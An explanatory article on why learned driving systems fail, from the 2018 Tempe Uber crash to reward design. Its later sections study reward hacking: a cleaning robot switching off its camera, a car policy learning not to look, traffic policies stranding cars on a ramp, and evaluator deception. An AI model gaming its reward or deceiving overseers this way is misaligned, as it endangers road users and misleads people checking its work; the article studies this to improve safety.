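# Reliability hazards in learned driving systems: degraded sensors, hardware and software faults, and reward hacking

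## How learned driving systems work and how they can fail

A learned driving system is software that steers, accelerates or brakes a road vehicle and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network with a hidden layer of four neurons that turned a coarse camera image into one of 30 steering positions. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that ALVINN steered for up to 22 miles without intervention. Early automated vehicles still mostly ran on rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Developers later used neural networks for much of perception and, in some cars, for driving as well. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched from hand-written driving commands to a single network in 2024, first in cities and, from the end of September,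 on highways.

A learned driving system can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail when every part works. Tracing one decision to brake through the system helps show how the second kind of failure happens.

### One braking decision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle was driving at 45 mph along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's own data, and its report shows in unusual detail how a modular driving system works.

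A modular system divides driving among separate programs, each of which passes its result to the next. First, cameras record colour and texture, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar (ranging by laser pulses) measures shape. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. Prediction software extends each object's path a few seconds into the future. Planning software then chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted paths, and actuation carries out the plan through the brakes, throttle and steering.

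In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres ahead. A firm stop from 45 mph on dry asphalt takes about 30 metres plus the distance covered before the brakes bite, so the car had enough room to stop. The failure began in the perception software, which kept changing her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the system predicted her path from the label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along the neighbouring lane and an unknown object to stay still. Each change of label also created a new object with no history. Without a record of her steady walk across the road, the software could not predict a collision, and the planner received nothing to brake for.

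By the time the software computed that a collision was imminent, the car was 1.2 seconds, or a little over 20 metres, from impact. It could not have stopped in that distance, but it could have slowed considerably. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only reduce the force of the impact. It left such cases to the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

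An end-to-end network would handle the same street without these hand-offs. Tesla engineer Daniel Kurek describes the approach as "pixels-to-actuation" in the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. The network passes camera pixels through many layers of learned arithmetic and outputs a path or steering and braking commands. The pixels that show the pedestrian must raise the braking output, but no layer has to contain an entry called "pedestrian" or a predicted path for her. A network that labels nothing cannot have the Uber software's defect, in which relabelling an object erased its history. However, an investigator who opens the log will find no line showing where the system missed the pedestrian. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) raises this objection to pure end-to-end designs. Waymo runs driverless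 taxis and competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in raising the objection, but the objection is sound.

Several developers now combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that is trained end to end but also produces explicit objects and road layouts, with a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network in the Mercedes-Benz CLA alongside a "classical safety stack". If the network in such a car proposes to drive on when it should brake, the checker can overrule it. How well this works depends on where the checker gets its information. Waymo says the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and no checker can veto a collision with a pedestrian who is missing from both the network's data and its own.

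### How the components learn

Developers usually train perception software by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. People mark the pedestrians, cars and signs in a large set of images. For each image *x* the network computes an output *f(x)*, and training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the average error between *f(x)* and the marked answer *y*. The marked answers can be unreliable. In his University of Waterloo lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki gives the choice between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" as an example of an unclear concept, and notes that a dependable label may take as many as six independent votes. A person on foot with a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash, is especially hard to label.

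Imitation of human drivers applies the same procedure to the driving itself. Each example pairs an observation with the action a human driver took, so nobody has to define good driving. The known weakness is that the network's outputs do not affect the next image during training, because the next recorded frame shows where the human went. On the road, a slightly wrong steering angle moves the car, the next image comes from a position where no human drove, and one error can lead to another. Kuutti and colleagues call this a distribution shift between training and operation. Pomerleau had already encountered a version of this problem with ALVINN, and he shifted and rotated its training images so that some showed the road from off-centre positions.

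Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. It is usually described in four parts: the possible states of the world *S*, the available actions *A*, the probabilities *P* that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function *R* that gives each step a numerical score. The policy, which is the function that maps observations to driving actions, selects an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward *r*. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward over a drive. A sparse reward arrives only at events such as a collision or a completed trip. A dense reward scores every time step, which speeds up learning but requires the designers to assign a number to everything they care about. Safety affects training only through *R* and what the simulator registers.

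Developers' recent statements show all of these methods in use, often in the same vehicle. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence for European regulators, describes the company's Full Self-Driving software as a network that imitates safe human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage and new rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. Waymo trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, after earlier relying heavily on manual driving data. The Chinese supplier Momenta has moved in the same direction within a year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025) describes a mass-produced system trained by imitation learning, with a reinforcement-learning version to follow. Momenta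 (2026) announces mass production of a system trained by reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. More than 800,000 vehicles carry a Momenta system, counting all versions.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, chooses its training method by task. In *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports the chief executive's explanation that recorded data are enough for perception, but planning needs far more experience because every action changes what other road users do next. Mobileye therefore trains planning in simulation, at up to "a billion training hours overnight", using a simulated sensing state instead of photorealistic images. A policy trained this way will encounter sensor errors in training only if engineers build them into the simulated state. None of these announcements discloses a reward function, so outsiders cannot check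 what the policies are rewarded for.

### Who has to act when the system fails

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well the car drives. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and must be ready to intervene at any time. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving as Level 2. Version 15 went to early testers in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), and its notes still include the word "Supervised".

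At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must resume driving when the system asks. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a snowstorm beginning. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over, so it must itself bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop in a safe place. It has to do this only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. The Uber test car's designated route was an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe.

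The safeguard against a missed pedestrian therefore depends on whether a human is supervising. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice the omission in time. The Tempe crash shows how weak that protection can be, since the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up only about one second before it. A driverless car has to detect its own failure, which is hard when the failure is that it did not register something. Developers may use one learned system in both roles. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the British developer Wayve, describes a single platform that ranges from hands-off driver assistance to driving without human supervision. A good record under supervision does not establish that the system is safe without it, because the record measures the car and its driver together.

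### Four causes of a missed pedestrian

Czarnecki lists nine sources of hazard in automated driving, including electrical faults, sensor limitations, machine-learning errors and cyber attacks. Four causes account for these hazards, excluding deliberate attacks.

A component can break. For example, a radar unit can lose power, so the measured gap to the car ahead stops updating. Engineers can make a design or coding error, as when map software assigns the speed limit of a parallel side road to a motorway. A function can also work as built but be inadequate for the situation, which safety engineers call a functional insufficiency. A detector that learned from one generation of cars, for instance, may fail on a vehicle with an unfamiliar shape. Finally, the training objective can be wrong. If a reward function rewards progress but does not penalise a short gap, a policy will learn to tailgate,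 and more training will make it tailgate more reliably. Czarnecki's list has no separate entry for a wrong objective, so it would have to go under machine-learning errors or inadequate driving behaviour, together with networks that learned the right task badly.

The cause of a driving fault is seldom clear from the car's behaviour alone. Tesla lists a fix for "minor tailgating behaviors" in its notes for version 14.3 but does not explain what caused them. It could have been the reward, the human driving examples used in training or an ordinary software bug.

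Suppose a car fails to brake at night for a person crossing an unlit road. One possible cause is a flipped bit in the memory that stores the network's weights, which makes the network miss a person it would otherwise have clearly detected. Another car of the same model without this fault would have braked. Hardware remedies include error-correcting memory, a second computer that compares results, and replacing the faulty part.

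In another version, the software discards the person's past positions, as Uber's did. The mistake would recur on new hardware and in every other car running that software, so engineers have to correct the design and test the correction. The requirement itself can also be missing. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the software could have passed a test against its specification.

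Alternatively, the detector may not be good enough at spotting pedestrians in dark clothing in poor light. Makers can then add training data or another kind of sensor, or narrow the operational design domain to lit streets. They also need a standard for "good enough". Czarnecki's sample requirement is to detect pedestrians within 10 metres, with a delay of at most half a second and a probability of a miss of one in a billion or less. With a half-second delay, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within those 10 metres only from about 20 mph or below. No feasible number of test encounters could directly confirm a miss probability of one in a billion.

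In the last version, the network has picked up a faint sign of the person, but training has taught it to drive on. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is there, *C* the penalty for hitting one and *B* the penalty for braking unnecessarily. Roughly, braking scores better than driving on only when *pC* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*. If *C* is 100 and *B* is 5, the policy that scores best drives on whenever *p* is below about 4.8 per cent. Nothing has broken, and the network has learned its task well. Further training on the same reward will not change the threshold, so the designers must change the penalties and train the network again.

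Real cases mix these causes. Investigators in Tempe found no mechanical defect, but the unstable labels suggest a weak function, the lost history was a design error, and the NTSB also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators. To check for a computer fault, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data on a healthy computer with the same software. If that computer brakes, the original one probably malfunctioned. If it does not, any of the other causes is still possible, and a broken sensor may have corrupted the recording. In a modular system, engineers can use the intermediate results to narrow the possibilities further. In an end-to-end network, they may have to change the training data or the reward, retrain, and compare the results.

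### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about these causes comes from very different sources, of which simulation matters most for learned driving. The value of a simulation test depends on whether it is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the software's output with a recording, in which the traffic does not respond to that output. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the simulated car and other road users react. Closed-loop results are only as good as the simulator. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi claims a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, measured by its own method. It also reports the view of Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, that simulators should be proven realistic before regulators use simulated driving tests. An average score like Waabi's could still hide poor realism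 in the rare scenes that matter most.

Fleet statistics measure how often vehicles crash but don't identify the causes. Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and concedes that its fleet comparison does not control for weather, light or traffic density. Even a perfectly controlled collision rate would not distinguish crashes caused by a weak detector from those caused by a bad reward. The table lists kinds of evidence that can help identify causes. Beam tests place a chip in a stream of particles to provoke bit flips, while fault injection introduces errors on purpose and follows their effects.

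| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | That a given reward and a given sensor blind spot make unsafe behaviour optimal, under stated assumptions | Whether a real vehicle meets the assumptions |
| Simulation | What a policy does in closed loop, including in crashes too dangerous to stage | Effects of anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Corrupted-data tests | How much performance falls with added fog, glare, dirt or a dead sensor | Whether artificial damage matches the real kind; in open loop, whether the car would crash |
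| Beam tests and fault injection | How often radiation upsets a chip; which errors reach the driving output | How often such errors cause crashes in traffic |
| Bug and recall records | Which defects occurred in actual software and vehicles, and what the fix was | True failure rates, since many faults go unnoticed or unreported |
| Defect investigations | How particular crashes unfolded, often with data that only the maker holds | How a hazard behaves that has not yet led to a known crash |

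## Theory: why training can reward a vehicle for what its sensors miss

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning the office or, with less work, by shutting off its camera. The second option is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward through behaviour that fails to serve the designers' purpose or even harms it. The paper traces this version of the problem to "partially observed goals". The designers want a clean office, but the robot can check the office only through an imperfect camera, so they end up rewarding what the camera shows.

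Driving has a partially observed goal too. Designers want a car to avoid collisions and near misses, but in training they can penalise only the recorded ones.

Learning systems have exploited cameras in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that misled the model scoring it by moving between the camera and the object it had to grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems and argues that the problem persists in recent large models. Its cases were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often reward hacking happens.

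### A model of corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem mathematically by adding a corruption function *C* to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function. Each state *s* has a true reward *R(s)*, the number the designers would assign if they knew everything, but the learner receives only the observed reward, *R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))*. *C* may leave the reward unchanged in most states but turn a low reward into a high one in a few. This happened in a boat-racing game where the learner circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning run would have earned.

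A corrupted reward can be wrong in the same direction every time the learner returns to a state. Repeated trials then don't average out the error, as they would with ordinary noise, but make the wrong value look more certain.

Everitt and colleagues measure how well a learner does under these conditions by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if *C* can be any function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof assumes all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward *R(s)* becomes 1 − *R(s)*. A different corruption function cancels this change, so the learner observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add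 up to exactly *t*, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

No real sensor errs that badly, and the theorem mainly shows that some assumption about the errors is necessary. But milder assumptions are not enough on their own. Everitt and colleagues also consider worlds in which only a few states are corrupt and good states are plentiful. Even there, a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do almost as badly as possible, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. Driving a car more miles with the same sensors would therefore not correct its reward.

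Skalse and colleagues study when it is safe to optimise a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that the true reward ranks higher. Suppose someone wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot never scores more for cleaning one room than for cleaning two.

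The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that, if policies may choose their actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. For a finite list of policies, less perfect proxies can also be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach, so a hackable reward need not lead to any hacking. The danger is greatest when the reversal affects the policies that score best.

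### Two routes

An invented example shows how a sensor blind spot can produce such a reversal. A car can take route A, an open, well-lit road, or route B, which runs past parked vans and unlit driveways. Its designers set a penalty of 100 for each near miss the sensors register.

| | Chance of a near miss per trip | Share the sensors register | True cost per trip | Observed cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
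| Route A | 2% | 95% | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.02 × 0.95 × 100 = 1.9 |
| Route B | 5% | 20% | 0.05 × 100 = 5.0 | 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.0 |

The learner minimises the observed cost, so it takes route B, which is two and a half times as dangerous. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an unregistered near miss is a state where *C* turns −100 into 0.

The policy needs no information about the near misses that the sensors missed. It can detect vans and darkness, it receives few penalties where they appear, and training reinforces behaviour that is rarely penalised. Raising the penalty for a near miss to 1,000 multiplies both observed penalties by ten, so their order stays the same. Longer training only makes the estimates of 1.9 and 1.0 more accurate. Capping the reward does not help either, because the highest possible reward here is already zero. Amodei and colleagues also note that a cap cannot stop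 the cleaning robot from closing its eyes.

Better sensors help here only if they register more of the near misses on route B. With route A at 95 per cent, they would have to register more than 38 per cent on route B before its observed cost exceeded route A's 1.9. Raising route A's share to 100 per cent would increase its observed cost to 2.0 and make route B look even better. The learner's mistake comes more from uneven detection than from low detection. If the sensors registered just 20 per cent of near misses on both routes, the observed costs would be 0.4 and 1.0, and the learner would correctly choose route A.

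### When it pays to look

The same arithmetic applies to how the car drives along route B. Suppose it could edge forward and look past the vans before committing. This cuts the chance of a near miss from 5 to 2 per cent, and the clearer view raises the share of near misses registered from 20 to 95 per cent. The true cost falls from 5.0 to 2.0, but the observed cost rises from 1.0 to 1.9. A policy trained on the observed cost will therefore learn not to look, even if looking takes no time, much like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

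A reward based on what actually happened, rather than on what the sensors registered, reverses the incentive. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Isele, Rahimi and colleagues tested such a reward in a traffic simulator. The car had to turn left across two lanes while objects 30, 60 or 90 metres long blocked its view. The researchers used lines of sight to work out which cars were hidden and removed them from the policy's input, but the simulator still penalised collisions with them. The policy lost 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, and gained 1 for a completed turn. The other cars never braked, so overlooking one was likely to end in a crash.

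One learned policy that could only wait or go collided in 28 to 37 per cent of trials, depending on the length of the obstruction. Another that could also creep forward collided in 4 to 7 per cent. The second policy was not programmed to look around obstacles, but creeping raised its score because a better view helped it avoid simulator penalties.

A hand-written rule that also crept forward had no collisions, because the researchers had tuned its safety margin until there were none. It took about 29 seconds per turn, roughly twice as long as the learned creeping policy, and ran out of time more often. The penalties may partly explain the learned policy's remaining crashes, because they can make a reckless turn score better than waiting, even when the reward is calculated from perfect information. Waiting the full 60 seconds loses 3 points, whereas a turn with a one-in-three chance of collision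 loses about 2.7 on average, ignoring the time it takes and any discounting of later rewards.

### How the gap enters training

Training can most directly reward a vehicle for what its sensors miss when developers compute the reward from the car's own perception. Suppose a program goes through recorded drives and subtracts points whenever the perception software reports an object too close to the car's path. The program subtracts nothing for a person the software never detected. A collision usually leaves other evidence, such as a jolt or a damaged bumper, but a near miss may leave none. If the pedestrian in Tempe had stepped back in time, a score based on the Uber car's predictions would have shown little or no sign of danger until the last second or so.

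Simulators can introduce the gap through sensors that work too well. The reward may then be correct in every simulated drive, but the policy learns to trust an empty view more than it should. Take a crossing where someone is about to step out on one approach in five. Suppose the real sensors miss 30 per cent of these people at night, the simulated sensors miss 1 per cent, and neither gives false alarms. When the real sensors show nobody, the chance that someone is there is

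0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

In the simulator it is about 0.25 per cent. With the same penalties as in the earlier braking example, braking is worthwhile above about 4.8 per cent. The best policy in the simulator therefore drives on where the best policy on the road would brake. The effect on the road is the same as that of reward hacking, although strictly speaking this is not reward hacking, because the policy does what the designers intended in the simulated world.

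Labels can also omit what the sensors miss. If people or programs mark pedestrians in recordings from the car's own sensors, they will not mark a pedestrian who left no trace in the recording. Training then teaches the detector to treat that spot as empty, and a test against the same labels scores the detector as correct when it misses the pedestrian. Annotators can add some of the missing labels by checking later frames, in which a hidden person may have come into view.

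Human judgement of whole drives has a similar weakness. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse training on the preferences of evaluators who see only part of what happened. They had AI assistants such as chatbots in mind, but the mathematics is general. An evaluator scores the visible record according to what they believe happened. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks (*J*<sub>obs</sub>) instead of how good it is (*J*).

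Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a resulting policy that falls short of the best one must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the policy more than they would the best one. In overjustification, the policy gives up true reward to make a good impression. If raters watched only front-camera clips, for example, a policy might learn to pass too close to cyclists outside the frame, or to brake conspicuously for harmless objects inside it. In their model, the policy sees everything and only the evaluator is partly blind, whereas a driving policy often shares the evaluator's blind spot. Such a policy can still learn from cues that go with missing penalties, as on route B, but it cannot respond to the hidden person.

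### Policies that do not learn on the road

A developer could object that none of this describes a car in traffic, because training takes place before release and the car does not adjust its policy to collect reward as it drives. The simulator also records where every pedestrian is, whether or not the simulated sensors detect them, so the reward can be based on actual positions.

A car with fixed software cannot discover a new exploit while driving, and the experiment by Isele and colleagues shows that a simulator can correctly reward a policy for events the policy could not see. But a fixed policy keeps whatever habits it acquired in training, and developers keep optimising after training ends when they choose which version to release. If one candidate behaves like route A and another like route B, and developers release the one with fewer recorded near misses per mile, they will choose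 the more dangerous version even though neither has learned anything further.

A simulator's data cover only the simulated world. If developers rebuild traffic scenes from fleet recordings, those scenes will also lack the pedestrians whom the sensors missed. In a simulation built from the logs of route B, a near miss would occur on about 1 per cent of trips instead of 5 per cent, and route B would still earn a higher "true" simulated reward than route A. Engineers can add hidden pedestrians by hand or at random, but they cannot use the logs to determine how many to add or where.

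We don't know how far this happens in commercial systems, because their reward functions are undisclosed. The theory also doesn't cover hidden or misreported states, which are normal for a car with a blind spot. Everitt and colleagues assume that the learner always knows which state it is in, and they leave the other cases as an open question. The next section covers experiments with simulated driving and traffic policies, which give some idea of how readily reward hacking occurs.

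### Rewards from an independent source

Everitt and colleagues do find conditions under which a learner can recover the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state's reward is observable only from that state, so the learner cannot check a false reading against another. They consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose that at most *q* states give false readings. The learner can find the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 1, three observation points are enough, because at least two of the three readings will be correct.

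For route B, this means scoring the near miss with data from a source other than the car that failed to register it. That source could be a roadside camera, a survey vehicle with better sensors, or another car approaching from the far side of the vans. A closed track with dummies in measured positions can serve as the reliable state. The extra sources have to fail for different reasons, because three cameras in the same fog provide little more information than one. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about combining several reward functions, since some bad behaviour may affect all of them together.

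Developers can use an independent source on a sample of drives to measure what share of near misses the car registers. They can then divide each route's registered near misses by that share, which gives 1.9 / 0.95 = 2.0 for route A and 1.0 / 0.20 = 5.0 for route B. The correction magnifies chance errors, because each registered near miss on route B counts as five. It also fails wherever the sensors register none of the near misses. Lang and colleagues similarly find that accounting for human evaluators' limited view can improve training, but that in some cases even unlimited feedback leaves the true reward ambiguous.

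Crashes are another partly independent signal, because an impact registers even when the cameras detect nothing. If one near miss in a hundred were a crash with an additional penalty of 10,000, the observed costs would become 3.9 for route A and 6.0 for route B, and the learner would choose A. But crashes would occur only once in 5,000 trips on route A and once in 2,000 on route B, so the policy would need a great many trips to learn from them, which makes this method unsuitable for training outside a simulator.

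Where no independent source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard. Their "quantilising" learner picks at random among all options with a high observed reward. In a small grid world with one genuine goal and one corrupt square, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The best version of the quantilising learner reached a true reward of 0.38, with large variation between runs. Choosing between the two routes by coin toss would give a true cost of 3.5, better than 5.0, but about half the trips would still go past the vans.

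### Treating unseen space as possibly occupied

The other remedy is to plan as if there were road users in the areas the car cannot see. According to *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024), a common approach is to work out everywhere these hypothetical road users could be in the next few seconds and keep clear of that whole region, called the forward reachable set. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) builds a version of this idea into a learned policy. For each intersecting lane, the policy's input includes a "ghost vehicle" at the farthest visible point, travelling at the permitted speed.

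Suppose the car can see 40 metres along a crossing road with a limit of 50 km/h. A ghost vehicle at the edge of its view could arrive in 2.9 seconds. If the car needs 4 seconds to cross, it has to wait. Once it has crept forward far enough to see 60 metres, the ghost would take 4.3 seconds to arrive, and the car can just get across. The car therefore benefits from creeping forward to look, without any penalty for a past near miss. This only works if traffic keeps to the assumed speed. A real driver doing 70 km/h would cover the 60 metres in 3.1 seconds, before the car had finished crossing.

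If designers assume the worst about every driveway, the car will hardly move. With a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the car instead keeps updating the probabilities of what may be in the hidden areas and chooses actions by their expected results. In principle, the reward can also account for hidden areas. Amodei and colleagues point out that designers can always write a reward in terms of observations and actions that is equivalent to the true goal. For a car, such a reward would have to penalise passing a van too fast even if nobody was behind it. They add that these rewards often depend on long histories and are too hard to use in practice.

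Learned versions have their own problems. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* reports that exploration is unstable when rewards are sparse and the policy has to choose many small actions. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021) finds that earlier reinforcement-learning methods could not generalise beyond the situations they trained on.

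All these methods also require the software to identify which space is unseen. For a parked van, the software can trace a line from the sensor to the van and mark everything behind it as hidden. But a film of dirt on a lens or low sun in a camera can produce an image that the software mistakes for an empty road. It then marks the space as seen and clear, and places no ghost vehicle there.

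## Simulation experiments: reward hacking and driving without looking

Academic researchers, unlike commercial developers, publish their reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely for eight kinds of problem. They wrote to the papers' authors for missing details.

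| Problem | Meaning | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Wrong order | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even if crashes are frequent | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loophole | The reward encourages a bad habit that policies pick up | A racing car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
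| Missing outcome | The reward leaves out something people care about | With no term for comfort, a car may accelerate harshly |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same harm | A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the set-up, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 papers |

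Knox and colleagues treat the first four as faults and the rest as warning signs.

Reward shaping adds hints to the reward, such as points for staying near the middle of the lane. Like other dense rewards, these hints speed up learning, but they can also change which policy scores best. One of the papers penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none discussed such a guarantee. Shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among the usual reward terms.

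### How many crashes a reward allows

Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions rank drives by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the scores, because the points for half a trip, together with any penalty for standing still, outweighed the penalty for crashing.

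They also worked out how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Suppose an arrival earns 1 point, a crash loses 10 and staying parked earns nothing. The scores break even at ten arrivals per crash. If each trip is 2 km long and the crash comes halfway, that is one crash every 21 km. The penalty would have to be about 500,000 points to move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres.

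Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 is estimated to. That estimate is rough, and one of the rewards came from a racing game, but neither fact makes much difference to a gap this large.

We cannot infer how the trained cars drove from the break-even point, because even a lenient reward can favour the safer of two equally fast policies. Leniency matters when a policy can save time by taking a risk, as at the blocked intersection in the experiment by Isele and colleagues.

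Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. If the penalty is heavy, a policy that crashes often early in training may learn not to move at all. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with rewards containing only penalties settled at almost zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Designers can also reward progress directly. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner trained only on safety terms avoided collisions well but scored 72.0 on a driving benchmark. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the benchmark score includes progress and comfort.

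Despite these flaws, Knox and colleagues did not see "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the driving literature. They suspect that designers had removed such loopholes by trial and error before publication. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of this process. The researchers first rewarded speed heavily, and the simulated car accelerated until it crashed. After they lowered that reward, the car learned to change lanes to survive longer, but it switched lanes endlessly. The researchers then added a reward for driving in the rightmost lane. Tuning like this removes the loopholes that designers notice in the scenes they test. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which gives it time to find others.

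### When a stronger policy finds the loophole

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as policies trained on flawed rewards become more capable. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on each proxy, and scored the policies by the true reward. Four of the proxies were for road traffic. In one traffic scenario, cars merged onto a highway from an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and the learned policy controlled the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration.

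One proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Stopping can raise the average speed, as in a hypothetical case with 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows the highway cars from 30 to 28 metres per second while the merging car does 20, the average is 27.6. If the ramp car stops instead, the highway cars keep doing 30 and the average is 28.5. The passengers on the ramp never arrive, but the proxy does not include their journey time.

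Another proxy measured speed only near the merge. This experiment is the closest one here to a sensor blind spot, because traffic on the rest of the road didn't affect the proxy reward. The true reward again fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues don't describe what the cars did, but they illustrate the general risk with a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The match is only partial, because the gap was in the reward rather than the policy's observations, and the harm was delay rather than injury.

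A third traffic proxy penalized lane changes too little and also led to a sudden drop in the true reward. A fourth penalized acceleration too little but did not lower it. Across all four tasks, five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so these counts don't show how common reward hacking is in ordinary driving research.

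The abrupt drops make testing harder because a team that tries out a small network may get little warning of what a larger one will do. Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together is not enough to rule out hacking, which occurred even though the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks. Better inputs and finer control did not help either. When the traffic policy could set its acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In a simulated epidemic, more disease testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

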